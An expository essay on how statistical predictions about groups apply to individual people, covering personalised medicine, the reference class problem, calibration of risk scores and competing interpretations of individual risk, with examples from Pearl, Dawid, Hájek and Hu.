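# Can a statistically trained system act in a particular person's interest?

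## What it takes to act for one person on knowledge about many

A statistically trained system learns from patterns in data about many people. Examples include risk scores that estimate a patient's chance of a stroke and the language models behind chatbots. People consult such systems about their own lives, and institutions use them to make decisions about individuals. The system usually has little or no earlier data on the person, so it relies on what happened to others. It is therefore an open question whether acting on its output serves that person, or only similar people on average. Medicine has studied this question longest, since every doctor who relies on a clinical trial applies results from a group to an individual patient.

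Yazdani and Boerwinkle explain in *Causal Inference in the Age of Decision Medicine* (2014) that officials and doctors need different things from the same data. An official setting health policy wants to know whether prescribing a drug across a population will produce more good outcomes without too many adverse events, while a physician wants to know what the drug will do for a particular patient. Researchers typically study a large sample and use the average response to predict how the next patient will respond. Yazdani and Boerwinkle point out that even "personalized" medicine in practice fits treatments to groups of patients who share a biomarker or a genetic trait.

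### One patient and one adviser

Suppose a man with a deadly disease asks an adviser, either a doctor or a computer program, whether to take the only available drug. Among people who match his recorded description, 49% recover with the drug and 21% recover without it. These figures come from *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022), which describes a hypothetical trial of 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated men, with chance deciding who gets the drug. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) uses the same figures in a sharp reply, which makes the example central to a dispute among statisticians.

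A system could arrive at such figures by training on records, each listing some of a person's features (age, sex, test results, treatment received) and what happened to that person afterwards. A computer procedure adjusts a formula until its outputs closely fit the recorded outcomes. When the adviser enters a new patient's features, the formula returns a figure for people with those features. With 2,000 men and a single feature, training amounts to counting. With hundreds of features, hardly any two people match on every one, so the system uses records of people who match on some, assuming that people with similar features tend to have similar outcomes. Someone also has to choose the features, and the choice affects the figure because the same man belongs to many groups with different recovery rates.

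The adviser also assumes that the patient resembles the people in the records. Dawid and Senn consider this "highly implausible" for clinical trials, because the entry rules make participants untypical of patients at large. They cite TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs made up of two sub-studies with nearly identical designs. Patients in the two sub-studies differed in important ways from the start, and even those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes in each. Dawid and Senn still think it can be reasonable to expect a drug's effect to have the same direction in other patients, if not exactly the same size. For the patient with the 49% and the 21%, it is simplest to assume a perfect match with the people in the records and see what remains uncertain.

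### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident someone is of it, and a physical feature of the world independent of what anyone thinks. Frequencies are one account of the physical kind. The 49% can be read as a frequency, the share of treated people in a group who recovered, or as a degree of belief, the adviser's confidence that this man will recover if he takes the drug. The odds at which the adviser would bet can measure that confidence. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2018) calls the first kind of reading "groupist" and the second "individualist". An adviser who knows nothing that sets the man apart from the rest of the group has good reason to adopt the frequency as their degree of belief. Another adviser, who has an extra test result,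 may reasonably hold a different degree of belief about the same man.

Potential outcomes are the outcomes a person would have with a treatment, written Y(1), and without it, written Y(0). A person's individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). If recovery counts as 1 and failure to recover as 0, the effect is +1 for someone who recovers only if treated, −1 for someone who recovers only if untreated, and 0 for someone whose outcome is the same either way. Each person either takes the treatment or doesn't, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

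The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects across a population. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean among people who share a recorded description. For the patient's description, it is 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28. Many papers call the CATE an "individualized" effect, but it is still an average, and no man in the group has an individual effect of 0.28. Treating 100 such men produces 28 more recoveries than leaving them untreated, but the drug could do this by saving 28 and harming none, or by saving 49 and killing 21.

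How a drug's effects vary between people can matter to a patient even when the average effect is zero. Mueller and Pearl imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might affect nobody's survival, or it might save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. A policy maker might treat these cases as equivalent, but they differ for a patient if the drug also temporarily relieves pain. If the drug doesn't affect survival, anyone could take it for the relief. If it saves some patients and kills others, someone with mild pain has good reason to avoid it, while someone in unbearable pain might accept the danger for a chance of being saved.

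An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to a person, each multiplied by its probability. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. If recovery is worth 100 to the patient and failure to recover is worth 0, taking the drug has an expected utility of 49 and not taking it has an expected utility of 21, so he should take it. Dawid and Senn note that when recovery is all that counts, the rule reduces to treating whenever the CATE is above zero.

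### Prediction, effect and value

Courts sometimes have to decide what is in one named person's interest, and a British case sets out fairly exactly what that involves. David James, a musician of about 68, was on a ventilator in critical care and could no longer make decisions about his treatment. His hospital asked for a declaration that doctors should withhold three invasive treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. Hale (2013), writing for the UK Supreme Court in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (Respondent) v James (Appellant)*, said that decision-makers in such a case must consider what the treatment involves, its prospects of success, its likely outcome for the patient, and what his own attitude to it is or would be. She disagreed with two judges in the court below insofar as they had asked what a reasonable patient would think, because the purpose of the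 test is to see matters "from the patient's point of view". She added that the patient's wishes need not prevail. The Supreme Court upheld the declaration because Mr James's condition had deteriorated badly by the time the lower court made it.

The test applies to people who cannot decide for themselves, but the factors it considers are relevant to any adviser. Acting in someone's interest takes knowledge of what is likely to happen to them, what an action would change for them, and what matters to them. An adviser can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

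A system can predict outcomes accurately and still be completely wrong about what a treatment does. Mueller and Pearl add to their invented trial an invented survey of 2,000 men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. The recovery rate was 70% both among those who took it and among those who avoided it. A system trained on the survey alone would correctly forecast a 70% chance of recovery for any man who had made his own choice. But someone who used the same records to measure the drug's effect would infer that it does nothing, whereas the effect in the trial is 28 percentage points. The two results are compatible because the men's choices were connected with how they would respond. Takers and avoiders were different sorts of patient, so comparing them mixes that difference with the effect of the drug.

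A system could be well justified in using a patient's HDL cholesterol level to estimate his risk of coronary heart disease, and still give him useless advice if it told him to raise that level. People with high levels of this "good cholesterol" did have less heart disease, and cardiologists long believed that it protected them. But drugs that raise HDL left the rate of heart disease unchanged, Yazdani and Boerwinkle report, and genetic variants that raise it do not affect the risk either.

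What matters to the patient enters the calculation through the utilities. Suppose the drug causes lasting side effects whether or not it works, and the patient counts them as a loss of 10 on the scale where recovery is worth 100. Taking the drug then scores 39 against 21 for declining it, so he should still take it. Another man with the same record and probabilities dreads the side effects and counts them as a loss of 30. For him the drug scores 19 against 21, so he should decline. The answer changes when the loss passes 28, and better estimates of the recovery rates would not show whether a particular man's loss is above or below that figure. Expected utility theory takes two separate inputs, a utility function for consequences and a probability function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains. Hale gives the everyday example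 that it cannot be in a patient's best interests to get food he dislikes when equally nutritious food is available.

### Best on the information and best in fact

Suppose the patient takes the drug and dies. That happens to 51 of every 100 men who follow the same advice, and some of them might have lived without the drug. The advice was still the best available if the adviser knew only the recorded description. Treating everyone who fits that description gives a recovery rate of 49%, and Dawid and Senn show that no other rule based on the same information does better. An adviser who knew whether each man would recover with the drug and without it could give him an option under which he recovers, if there is one. If the drug kills 21 in every 100 men who would have lived without it, 70 in every 100 would recover under that adviser.

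An adviser who lacks such knowledge should sometimes, it seems, pass over the option most likely to be best in fact. The philosopher Frank Jackson devised an example in 1991. Jill, a physician, has three drugs to choose from for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 100 to a cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. B and C each have an even chance of being the best drug, so each has an expected utility of 0, compared with 90 for A. It seems that Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug in fact.

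Objectivists reject that conclusion. They hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences, and Fred Feldman applies this even to cases built like Jackson's. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends the opposing view, that rightness depends on what a reasonable person could judge best given the uncertainty, though she grants that the example alone does not prove it. She also observes that people naturally speak in both ways afterwards. If Jill learns that blood type determines which drug cures, she may say that B would have been the right choice, and she will do better next time. Her patient may say that she was right to prescribe the safe drug. Similarly, the designers of a statistically trained system need to know how cases turned out so they can improve it, but one bad result does not mean the system's advice was bad.

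"The information" can mean what the adviser had or what the adviser could easily have found out. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism show the difference. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in an accident she could not have foreseen. Bob gives his children a hamburger that he would have noticed was rotten if he had paid attention. An adviser who relies on a patient's record when the patient's answer to one question would have reversed the advice is closer to Bob.

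### Calculators, recommenders and chatbots

Risk calculators deal mainly with the first kind of knowledge, what is likely to happen. Dawid describes COVR, a program whose output can inform expert testimony when a court considers committing someone to psychiatric care. A typical output puts the likelihood that a named person will commit a violent act in the next several months at between 20% and 32%, with a best estimate of 26%. This figure is about one person but is based on what other people did. It also doesn't show whether commitment, treatment or anything else would lower the risk, or what the person would lose as a result.

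A treatment recommender goes further, because it has to compare actions. PETRUSHKA, a tool from the University of Oxford, helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant. It draws on 130 randomised trials with over 40,000 participants and on the health records of more than 25 million primary care patients in England, according to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*. Patients rank the side effects they most want to avoid. The tool combines these preferences with its prediction models to rank the drugs for each patient, as Ostinelli and colleagues describe in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*.

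More than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK took part in a randomised trial of PETRUSHKA. According to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, those whose antidepressant was chosen with the tool were around 40% less likely to stop taking it within eight weeks than those who had usual care, and by 24 weeks they reported greater improvement in depression and anxiety. This is good evidence that the tool helps patients on average. It is the same kind of evidence as the 28 percentage points, and it does not show whether the drug at the top of a given patient's list was the best one for that patient.

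Chatbots have no fixed list of inputs and no single outcome to predict. A language model learns from a vast amount of text which words tend to come next, and developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a drug may get a forecast, a claim about what the drug would change and a suggestion about what to care about, all in one paragraph and without figures. The user can also mention things a risk calculator has no field for, such as a fear of needles or a daughter's wedding in the spring, but the chatbot's response to them still depends on patterns it learned from other people's words.

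## Choosing the group a person is compared with

A person's reference class is the group whose records are used to produce a figure about that person, and different descriptions of the person can pick out different groups. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Suppose 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, and nobody has figures for people with both traits. Fred's doctor then has two sound statistics but no obvious estimate of Fred's own risk.

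The logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named it the reference class problem and proposed a rule for dealing with it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). The problem was pressing for him because he held that probabilities are frequencies, and a frequency belongs to a group. On that view, Fred has no probability of heart disease until someone picks a group for him, and many philosophers took this as a reason to abandon the frequency account.

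### Hájek's two problems

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek divided the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is whether Fred has a single correct probability of heart disease. The epistemological problem is which class his doctor should use to decide how worried to be.

Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem goes away once people accept that every probability is conditional on something. Fred's probability is 15% given his cholesterol and 9% given his smoking. These don't conflict, just as a town can be ten miles from one city and forty from another. But Hájek concedes that the doctor deciding whether to treat Fred still has a problem, because she needs a single probability to compare expected utilities.

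In his view, the problem also extends beyond frequency accounts of probability. Rival accounts, he argued, either face their own version of it or avoid it by leaving unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. This claim is broad, so it is worth testing against each account.

On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so it depends on how someone divides up the cases. Bacchus and colleagues describe an object of unknown colour. If "white" is the only colour word in use, there are two cases, white and not white, and the probability of white is 1/2. If the non-white things are divided into red and blue, there are three cases and the probability drops to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the object. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. Rudolf Carnap's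 version of this account has a similar weakness, because it is built on formal languages and the measure of support depends on their vocabulary. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. If the set-up is Fred, one could describe him as a smoker, as a man with high cholesterol or as both, and each description may go with a different tendency.

Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, have the best reply. They can say that Fred's doctor doesn't need to choose a class and should simply ask how confident she is of heart disease given everything she knows about him. But she has no data on people with both traits, so her answer depends on her prior opinion of how smoking and cholesterol interact. She now has to choose a prior instead of a class, and a colleague who chooses a different one can accept the same two statistics, reason just as consistently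 and reach a different figure. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a related objection to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors read probabilities about single patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should count, and that it remains whatever the resulting number is called.

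In *Reviving Frequentism*, Hubert (2020) thinks that physics can supply a privileged starting point. He derives probabilities from the space of all possible positions and momenta of a system's particles, using the long-run frequencies that almost all starting conditions would produce. He accepts that some ordinary talk of probability falls outside this account and needs another interpretation. Even if Hubert is right about the foundations, Fred's doctor doesn't know the state of Fred's particles. She knows a few coarse facts about him and must still decide which of them to use, so Hájek's epistemological problem remains.

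### Alfred at the rodeo

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced a well-known example about a rodeo where some spectators got in without paying. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) quotes Renée Bolinger's version, in which 99% of the people at the rodeo did not pay, compared with only 10% of the former Boy Scouts there and 33% of the Canadians. One person there, Alfred, is the only Canadian former Boy Scout present.

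Alfred's probability of not having paid is therefore 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33. An organiser who relied on the first figure would conclude that he was almost certainly a gatecrasher, and one who relied on the second would let him in. Both would be using correct statistics. The group that matches Alfred best is Canadian former Boy Scouts, but he is its only member, and whether he paid is what is in dispute.

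### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. It works well when one class lies inside another. Suppose 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and Eric has jaundice. His doctor should be 80% confident that he has hepatitis. If she learns that he also has a fever, and knows that nearly all patients with jaundice and fever have hepatitis, she should switch to the narrower class and be nearly certain.

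Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin about someone who ignored a narrower comparison group. Most of the attendants at his club in Washington were black, and few of the members were. A white woman handed Franklin, a black member, her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so if she had considered only the black men at the club who were not in uniform, she would have seen that Franklin was not an attendant.

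The rule gives no answer for Alfred, because neither of his classes, Boy Scouts and Canadians, is a subclass of the other. Reichenbach thought the only option in such cases was to collect data on people who belong to both classes. Fred's doctor could reasonably do that if she has time, but for Alfred there is nobody else to collect data on. The philosopher Henry Kyburg later built a more elaborate system of rules on Reichenbach's idea. Bacchus and colleagues report that this system can only place Fred's probability of heart disease between 0 and 1, which is true of any probability.

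It is also hard to say what counts as a class. Eric, who has jaundice, belongs to the class made up of himself and all the jaundiced patients who do not have hepatitis. This class is narrower than the class of all jaundiced patients, and almost nobody in it has hepatitis, so a doctor who applied Reichenbach's rule literally would conclude that Eric almost certainly does not have the disease. Kyburg and others banned classes defined with an "or", but the ban also excludes useful statistics. Tay-Sachs disease occurs in babies from two populations, Jews of east European descent and French Canadians from one region. If a doctor knows only that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have the disease, the ban would require her to ignore that figure.

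The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1977 that a proper reference class is homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the rate of the outcome. The class of jaundiced patients is not homogeneous, because those with a fever have a higher rate of hepatitis than the rest. Homogeneity is attractive because it would guarantee that the adviser had left out nothing relevant. But Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify it with a finite amount of data, because it concerns every possible way of dividing the class.

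Suppose 100 people all have a true risk of 20%, and a researcher splits them into halves by an irrelevant trait, such as whether their house number is odd. In about one split in twenty, the observed rates in the two halves will differ by 16 percentage points or more. With so few people, a researcher who tries enough traits will find some that seem relevant only by chance, and will usually miss a trait that really shifts the risk by five points.

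### Counting possible worlds

Bacchus and colleagues tried to use all the statistics at once instead of looking for the right class. Their random-worlds method starts with every possible "world", meaning every way the properties under discussion could be distributed across a population. It discards the worlds that contradict what one knows and counts the rest as equally likely. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is the share of the remaining worlds in which he has it, as the population grows without limit. With the jaundice statistic alone, this is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if the doctor learns that Eric is tall, because nothing she knows connects height with hepatitis.

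The method can also give an answer where Reichenbach's rule has none. If two classes share only the person in question, and the outcome has rate *a* in one and *b* in the other, the degree of belief is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Two rates of 80% combine to about 94%, as if two independent witnesses had given the same testimony. A rate of 50% leaves the other rate unchanged. For Alfred, 10% and 33% combine to about 5%, so he very probably paid.

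That figure does not account for the fact that 99% of the whole crowd did not pay. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds of not having paid in the two classes, which is correct if half of all spectators failed to pay and the two traits are independent, both among payers and among gatecrashers. If 99% failed to pay, the product must also be divided by the whole crowd's odds of 99 to 1, and Alfred's probability of not having paid falls to about 0.0006. It falls because a group in which most people pay is much more unusual in a crowd where 99% did not pay than in one where half did not.

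Fred's two classes probably overlap too much for the theorem to apply. If a doctor used the formula anyway, she would estimate his risk at under 2%, lower than either statistic, because the formula treats any rate below one half as evidence against heart disease. If 5% of people in general get heart disease, the calculation that includes this rate puts Fred's risk at about 25%. Bacchus and colleagues cite a separate result, by Shastri, for cases where the general rate is known. Both calculations rest on an assumption about how the two traits combine, and the two statistics don't contain that information.

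The random-worlds method also yields no value in some cases. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that almost all Quakers are pacifists and almost no Republicans are. The degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist could be 1, 0 or 1/2, depending on which "almost" is stricter, if either is.

A worse limitation for statistically trained systems is that the basic method cannot learn from samples. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, it still gives a bird outside the sample a 1/2 probability of flying, because it treats sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated populations. A variant by the same researchers does learn from samples, but much too readily. Given that all giraffes are tall, it infers that nearly everything is tall.

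### Narrow groups and precise figures

Collecting more data does not solve this problem. An adviser would need records of people who share every one of Fred's recorded traits, and the number of possible descriptions grows faster than any collection of records. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as "smokes" and "has diabetes", make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different descriptions, so a million records contain an average of about one person per description.

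Small groups give unreliable rates. The standard error measures how far the rate in a sample typically falls from the true rate. For a true rate *p* and a group of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In a group of 100 with a true rate of 20%, it is 4 percentage points, so the observed rate will usually lie between 12% and 28%. Halving the error takes four times as many people, but each yes-or-no feature added to the description halves the average group size. The table assumes a million records spread evenly over the descriptions and a true rate of 20%.

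| Yes-or-no features used | People per description | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31,250 | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 977 | 1.3 points |
| 13 | 122 | 3.6 points |
| 15 | 31 | 7.2 points |
| 20 | about 1 | the observed rate is 0% or 100% |

Real records contain plenty of people with common combinations of traits but none with unusual ones, so the trade-off is harshest for unusual people.

A wide group has the opposite fault, since its rate may be precise but wrong for the person. Suppose the true rate among people exactly like Fred is 30%, and the rate in a large general group is 20%. The general figure is 10 points too low for people like him, and adding more records to the general group won't correct that. It is still the better guess when the narrow group has fewer than 21 people, because the narrow group's standard error is then more than 10 points. Fred's doctor can't use this calculation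 to choose between the groups, because she would need a good estimate for the narrow group to know that the gap is 10 points.

Very small groups can also give misleading figures. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) describes a hypothetical bank with millions of records, three of which match an applicant with a very high income and a favourable profile. Two of those three people happened to default on their loans. It would be silly to refuse the applicant because of this two-thirds default rate when the other records show that people with high incomes tend to repay. The bank should rely on that general pattern, even though it comes from people who do not match the applicant exactly.

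### How a trained model chooses

Training a model, as Roth and Tolbert put it, amounts to finding the groupings automatically, so nobody names a reference class, but the problem of choosing one remains. The grouping is easiest to see in a decision tree, which divides people by a series of questions and gives each person the rate in the final group they reach. A designer who requires at least 100 people in every final group sets the trade-off between narrow groups and precise rates for everyone the model scores.

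Other models have no such visible groups. A nearest-neighbour model averages the outcomes of the records most similar to the new person, so someone must decide whether a ten-year difference in age matters more than a ten-point difference in blood pressure. A simple regression adds up a fixed contribution from each feature. Smoking then adds the same amount at every age, so the records of 30-year-olds help to determine how much it adds to a 70-year-old man's estimated risk. Every record has some influence on his estimate, and the form of the equation determines how much.

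Höltgen and Williamson cite the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who suspected that people come to count things as similar because predictions that group them together have worked. Predictive success rules out many bad groupings, but it often leaves several good ones, so the data may not show which people are relevantly similar. Oliver Buchholz argued in 2023 that neural networks can in some cases overcome this reference class problem because they learn from very many features without merely memorising the records. Roth and Tolbert reply that several good groupings still remain, since equally accurate networks frequently disagree about the same people.

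The choice of training records can also change a person's prediction. Höltgen and Williamson trained models on US census data to predict people's incomes, using either the latest year of records or the latest four. The two versions were about equally accurate on the following year's records. Yet in the four largest states, for well-tuned models, around 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%, and overall accuracy was no basis for choosing one version over the other.

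### What one person's score means

Designers often test a risk score's calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score of 8 stands for a risk of 80%, about 80% of the people who score 8 should have the outcome. Many writers on fairness want this to hold separately within groups such as races, arguing that a score of 8 then "means the same thing" for a black person and a white person.

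Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups cannot guarantee this, because a real person belongs to many groups. She imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. The score is calibrated within each race, each age group, and each combination of the two, but not within each sex. Of the men who score 8, 92.5% have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women. Among people with her score, Emily's risk is 80% if she is compared with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if she is compared with women, and 70% if she is compared with 20-year-old white women. Hu thinks writers have missed this difficulty partly because the people in their examples have only one trait, such as which of two rooms they are in.

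If these are all the facts available, it is surely better to use 70%, the rate in the narrowest of these groups, than 80%. But this applies Reichenbach's rule again, and the 70% holds only until someone mentions another relevant fact, such as that Emily has a disability. Using 70% also means setting aside the 80% that the score was supposed to convey.

Calibrating the score within more groups reduces the problem, and there are methods for handling many overlapping groups at once. Hu answers that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, since for any other predictor one can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. This argument alone is weaker than it seems, because no adviser could identify such a group before seeing the errors. The group is as artificial as the class of hepatitis-free patients plus Eric. Emily's case is more troubling because it involves only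 race, age and sex.

Hu also makes an argument that does not depend on artificial groups. To know that calibration within races settles what Emily's score means, we would already have to know that race is the right reference class for her, and likewise for everyone else the system scores. If we had a general method for finding each person's right class, we could look up the rate in that class and would not need to check calibration.

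## What a probability about one person can mean

A doctor who has settled on a comparison group still has to explain what the group's rate means for her patient. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie explained in the New York Times why she had chosen a preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. She added that the risk is different for each woman, so she seems to have taken the 87% as a fact about herself.

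The number apparently came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a genetic testing firm, where Dawid found it. The site listed risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in BRCA1 or a second gene, BRCA2. That figure is the top of a range for a large and mixed group. A risk by age 70 also normally includes cancers before 37, an age Jolie had reached without one. Dawid asks whether she or her doctors were right to read the figure as her individual risk.

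Few people have a settled view of what such a figure means. Dawid cites a survey in which pedestrians in five cities explained what they understood by "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". Several thought three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

### From the group to the person

Someone who equates probability with frequency needs a reason to apply a group's frequency to one of its members. The usual reason is that the cases are repeated trials under identical conditions, like tosses of a single coin. But the women whose data produced the 87% figure surely differed in some respects that affect breast cancer.

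An adviser who treats probability as a degree of belief needs to assume less. She only has to regard the cases as exchangeable, which means that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect how likely she thinks they are. For example, she thinks heads, heads, tails is exactly as likely as heads, tails, heads. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that if she regards an endless series of tosses as exchangeable, she must be certain that the share of heads will settle at some value *p*, though she may not know which. He also proved that if she learned *p* and nothing else, she would have to adopt it as her probability of heads on each toss.

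Exchangeability therefore justifies using the group's rate as her probability for a member, even when she knows that the members differ. An examiner may know that some students are much brighter than others. As long as she can't tell which, she can use the overall failure rate as her probability that a student called Karl will fail. If she learns that Karl is particularly bright, the overall rate is no longer the right probability for him, even though it hasn't changed.

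Several such probabilities can apply to Karl at once. Suppose he fails 5% of his other exams, while 40% of the other students fail Statistics. Either number is a reasonable probability that he will fail Statistics, for someone who knows only that number. An examiner with the full table of results ought to combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam. Dawid notes that a general method exists in principle, but it takes advanced mathematics and is hard to carry out.

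Even if Karl could resit Statistics many times, his own failure rate need not match any risk that was there from the start, because a person's long-run record can be partly a product of chance. Suppose each failure damages his confidence and each pass restores it. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After every draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on the luck of the early draws. Before the first draw, the sensible probability of red is 1/2, whatever the long-run share turns out to be. Dawid sees the same difficulty in criminal careers, where committing one offence may make the next more likely.

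Dawid calls the rate among people who match on a few chosen features an "individualized" risk, to distinguish it from a truly individual one, and he grants that it can be very helpful. He finds little evidence that the rate approaches a fixed value, which he calls the "deep" risk, as the adviser adds more features. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the matching groups keep getting smaller.

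Some critics of violence-risk scores tried to express the gap between group and person as a margin of error. In 2007, Hart and colleagues used the example of a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They calculated that over 10,000 deals the player can be 95% certain of winning between 74% and 76% of the time, but that for a single deal the interval widens to between 12% and 99%. Dawid rejects the single-deal interval as a misuse of the formula. The success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and the player still knows that his probability of winning is 75%, even though he is very unsure whether he will win.

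### From the person to the group

Dawid's second route starts instead with probabilities for individual cases, which a forecaster may assign by any method. Dawid asks how these probabilities must relate to what happens. His test compares forecasts with outcomes, so it doesn't require assuming that "true" probabilities exist. It has four stages, each harder to pass than the last.

The weakest test is overall calibration, which requires the average forecast over a long series to match the share of events that occur. Where it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day passes. So does one who always knows the next day's weather and says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one.

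Probability calibration, the kind designers often check in risk scores, compares each forecast value with how often the event happens when that value is given. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain still passes if it rains on half of those days.

Subset calibration requires forecasts to match the frequency of rain on any set of days that the tester picks without looking at the weather or the forecaster's information. If it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% fails this test, because the tester could pick every second day and it would rain on all of those days or none of them.

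The strictest test lets the tester pick the days using everything the forecaster knew, and nothing more. The tester might pick Tuesdays that follow two wet days, for example. In a climate where each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, wet or dry, half of all days are wet. A constant forecast of 50% would therefore pass on any set of days chosen in advance, but it would fail on days after rain, because 80% of those are wet.

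A forecaster with consistent beliefs must be certain that her own forecasts will pass all four tests, so a failure at any stage discredits the forecasts. The last test is so strict that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the series goes on. Group frequencies therefore almost completely determine individual risks, even though Dawid had assumed nothing about where those risks come from.

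His simplest example is a violence score that sorts offenders into nine categories. If the category is all the forecaster knows about a person, she passes only if the individual risk she gives is the actual reoffending rate for that category.

The result has serious limits. It holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change her figures for any finite number of people and still pass the test, which means the result doesn't fix any single person's number. There is also no general method for finding the right forecasts. For any method that calculates tomorrow's forecast from past weather, there is a possible climate in which it rains whenever the forecast is 50% or less and stays dry otherwise, and the method's forecasts would be badly wrong there. The test also depends on arranging people in a single sequence, and different orders can lead to conflicting requirements.

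The risks also depend on what Dawid calls an information base, the facts the forecaster takes into account. Suppose doctors who know only that a woman has a certain mutation correctly give her a 60% risk. Doctors who also know each woman's family history might give some women with the mutation 40% and others 80%. Both sets of forecasts can pass the test for their own information, provided the second set averages 60% across these women. Even if complete knowledge of biology would turn every risk into 0% or 100%, the 60% would remain correct for doctors who lack that knowledge, though doctors who have the family history should use it.

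Dawid tentatively views an individual risk as a considered personal judgment backed by a good track record. To assess the risk that Cain, a prisoner seeking parole, will commit a violent act, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and others and decide at what odds he would bet. Others should trust his figure only if his past forecasts had matched outcomes in suitable tests. They should not ask how close it is to Cain's objective risk, because Dawid thinks "there are no such things" as objective individual risks. More detailed information allows sharper forecasts but makes them harder to keep calibrated. A court might therefore prefer to use a short list of features set by statute and let prisoners appeal if the list omits something important about them.

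### A patient's risk as a degree of belief

Doctors tend to talk as though each patient has an objective risk. Fuller, in *Epidemiologic Evidence*, examines a Mayo Clinic chart about statins, which lower cholesterol. Over ten years, three in every 100 people in a low-risk population have a heart attack without a statin, and two in every 100 with one. A doctor might tell a patient that a statin will lower his risk from 3% to 2%. Fuller concludes that the doctor must mean a propensity, a physical tendency in this patient towards a heart attack, because the drug acts on the patient's arteries and not on the doctor's opinions.

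He doubts that the studies can support such a claim. Heart attacks result from fatty plaques and blood clots, and nobody has shown that these processes are a matter of chance. If they aren't, each person's true figure is either 0% or 100%, and 3% describes nobody. Even if patients do have propensities, the group's average may be far from most patients' figures. The studies also don't examine the features of a person that would produce a propensity. One could find a 3% propensity in a 100-sided die by counting three orange faces, but a clinical study is more like an urn of 100 balls, three of them orange. Someone who has drawn a ball without looking can be 3% confident that it is orange, but that figure comes from the contents of the urn and not from any feature of the ball.

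Fuller proposes that doctors read the 3% in the same way, as the degree of belief, or credence, that the evidence makes reasonable. The doctor can then decide about the drug by comparing the credence for the patient with and without treatment. Differences between patients no longer make the figure wrong, since it expresses the doctor's uncertainty about where in the group this patient falls. Fuller also hopes this reading will reduce the anxiety and overtreatment that come from telling every healthy person that they have a personal risk and that a pill will reduce it.

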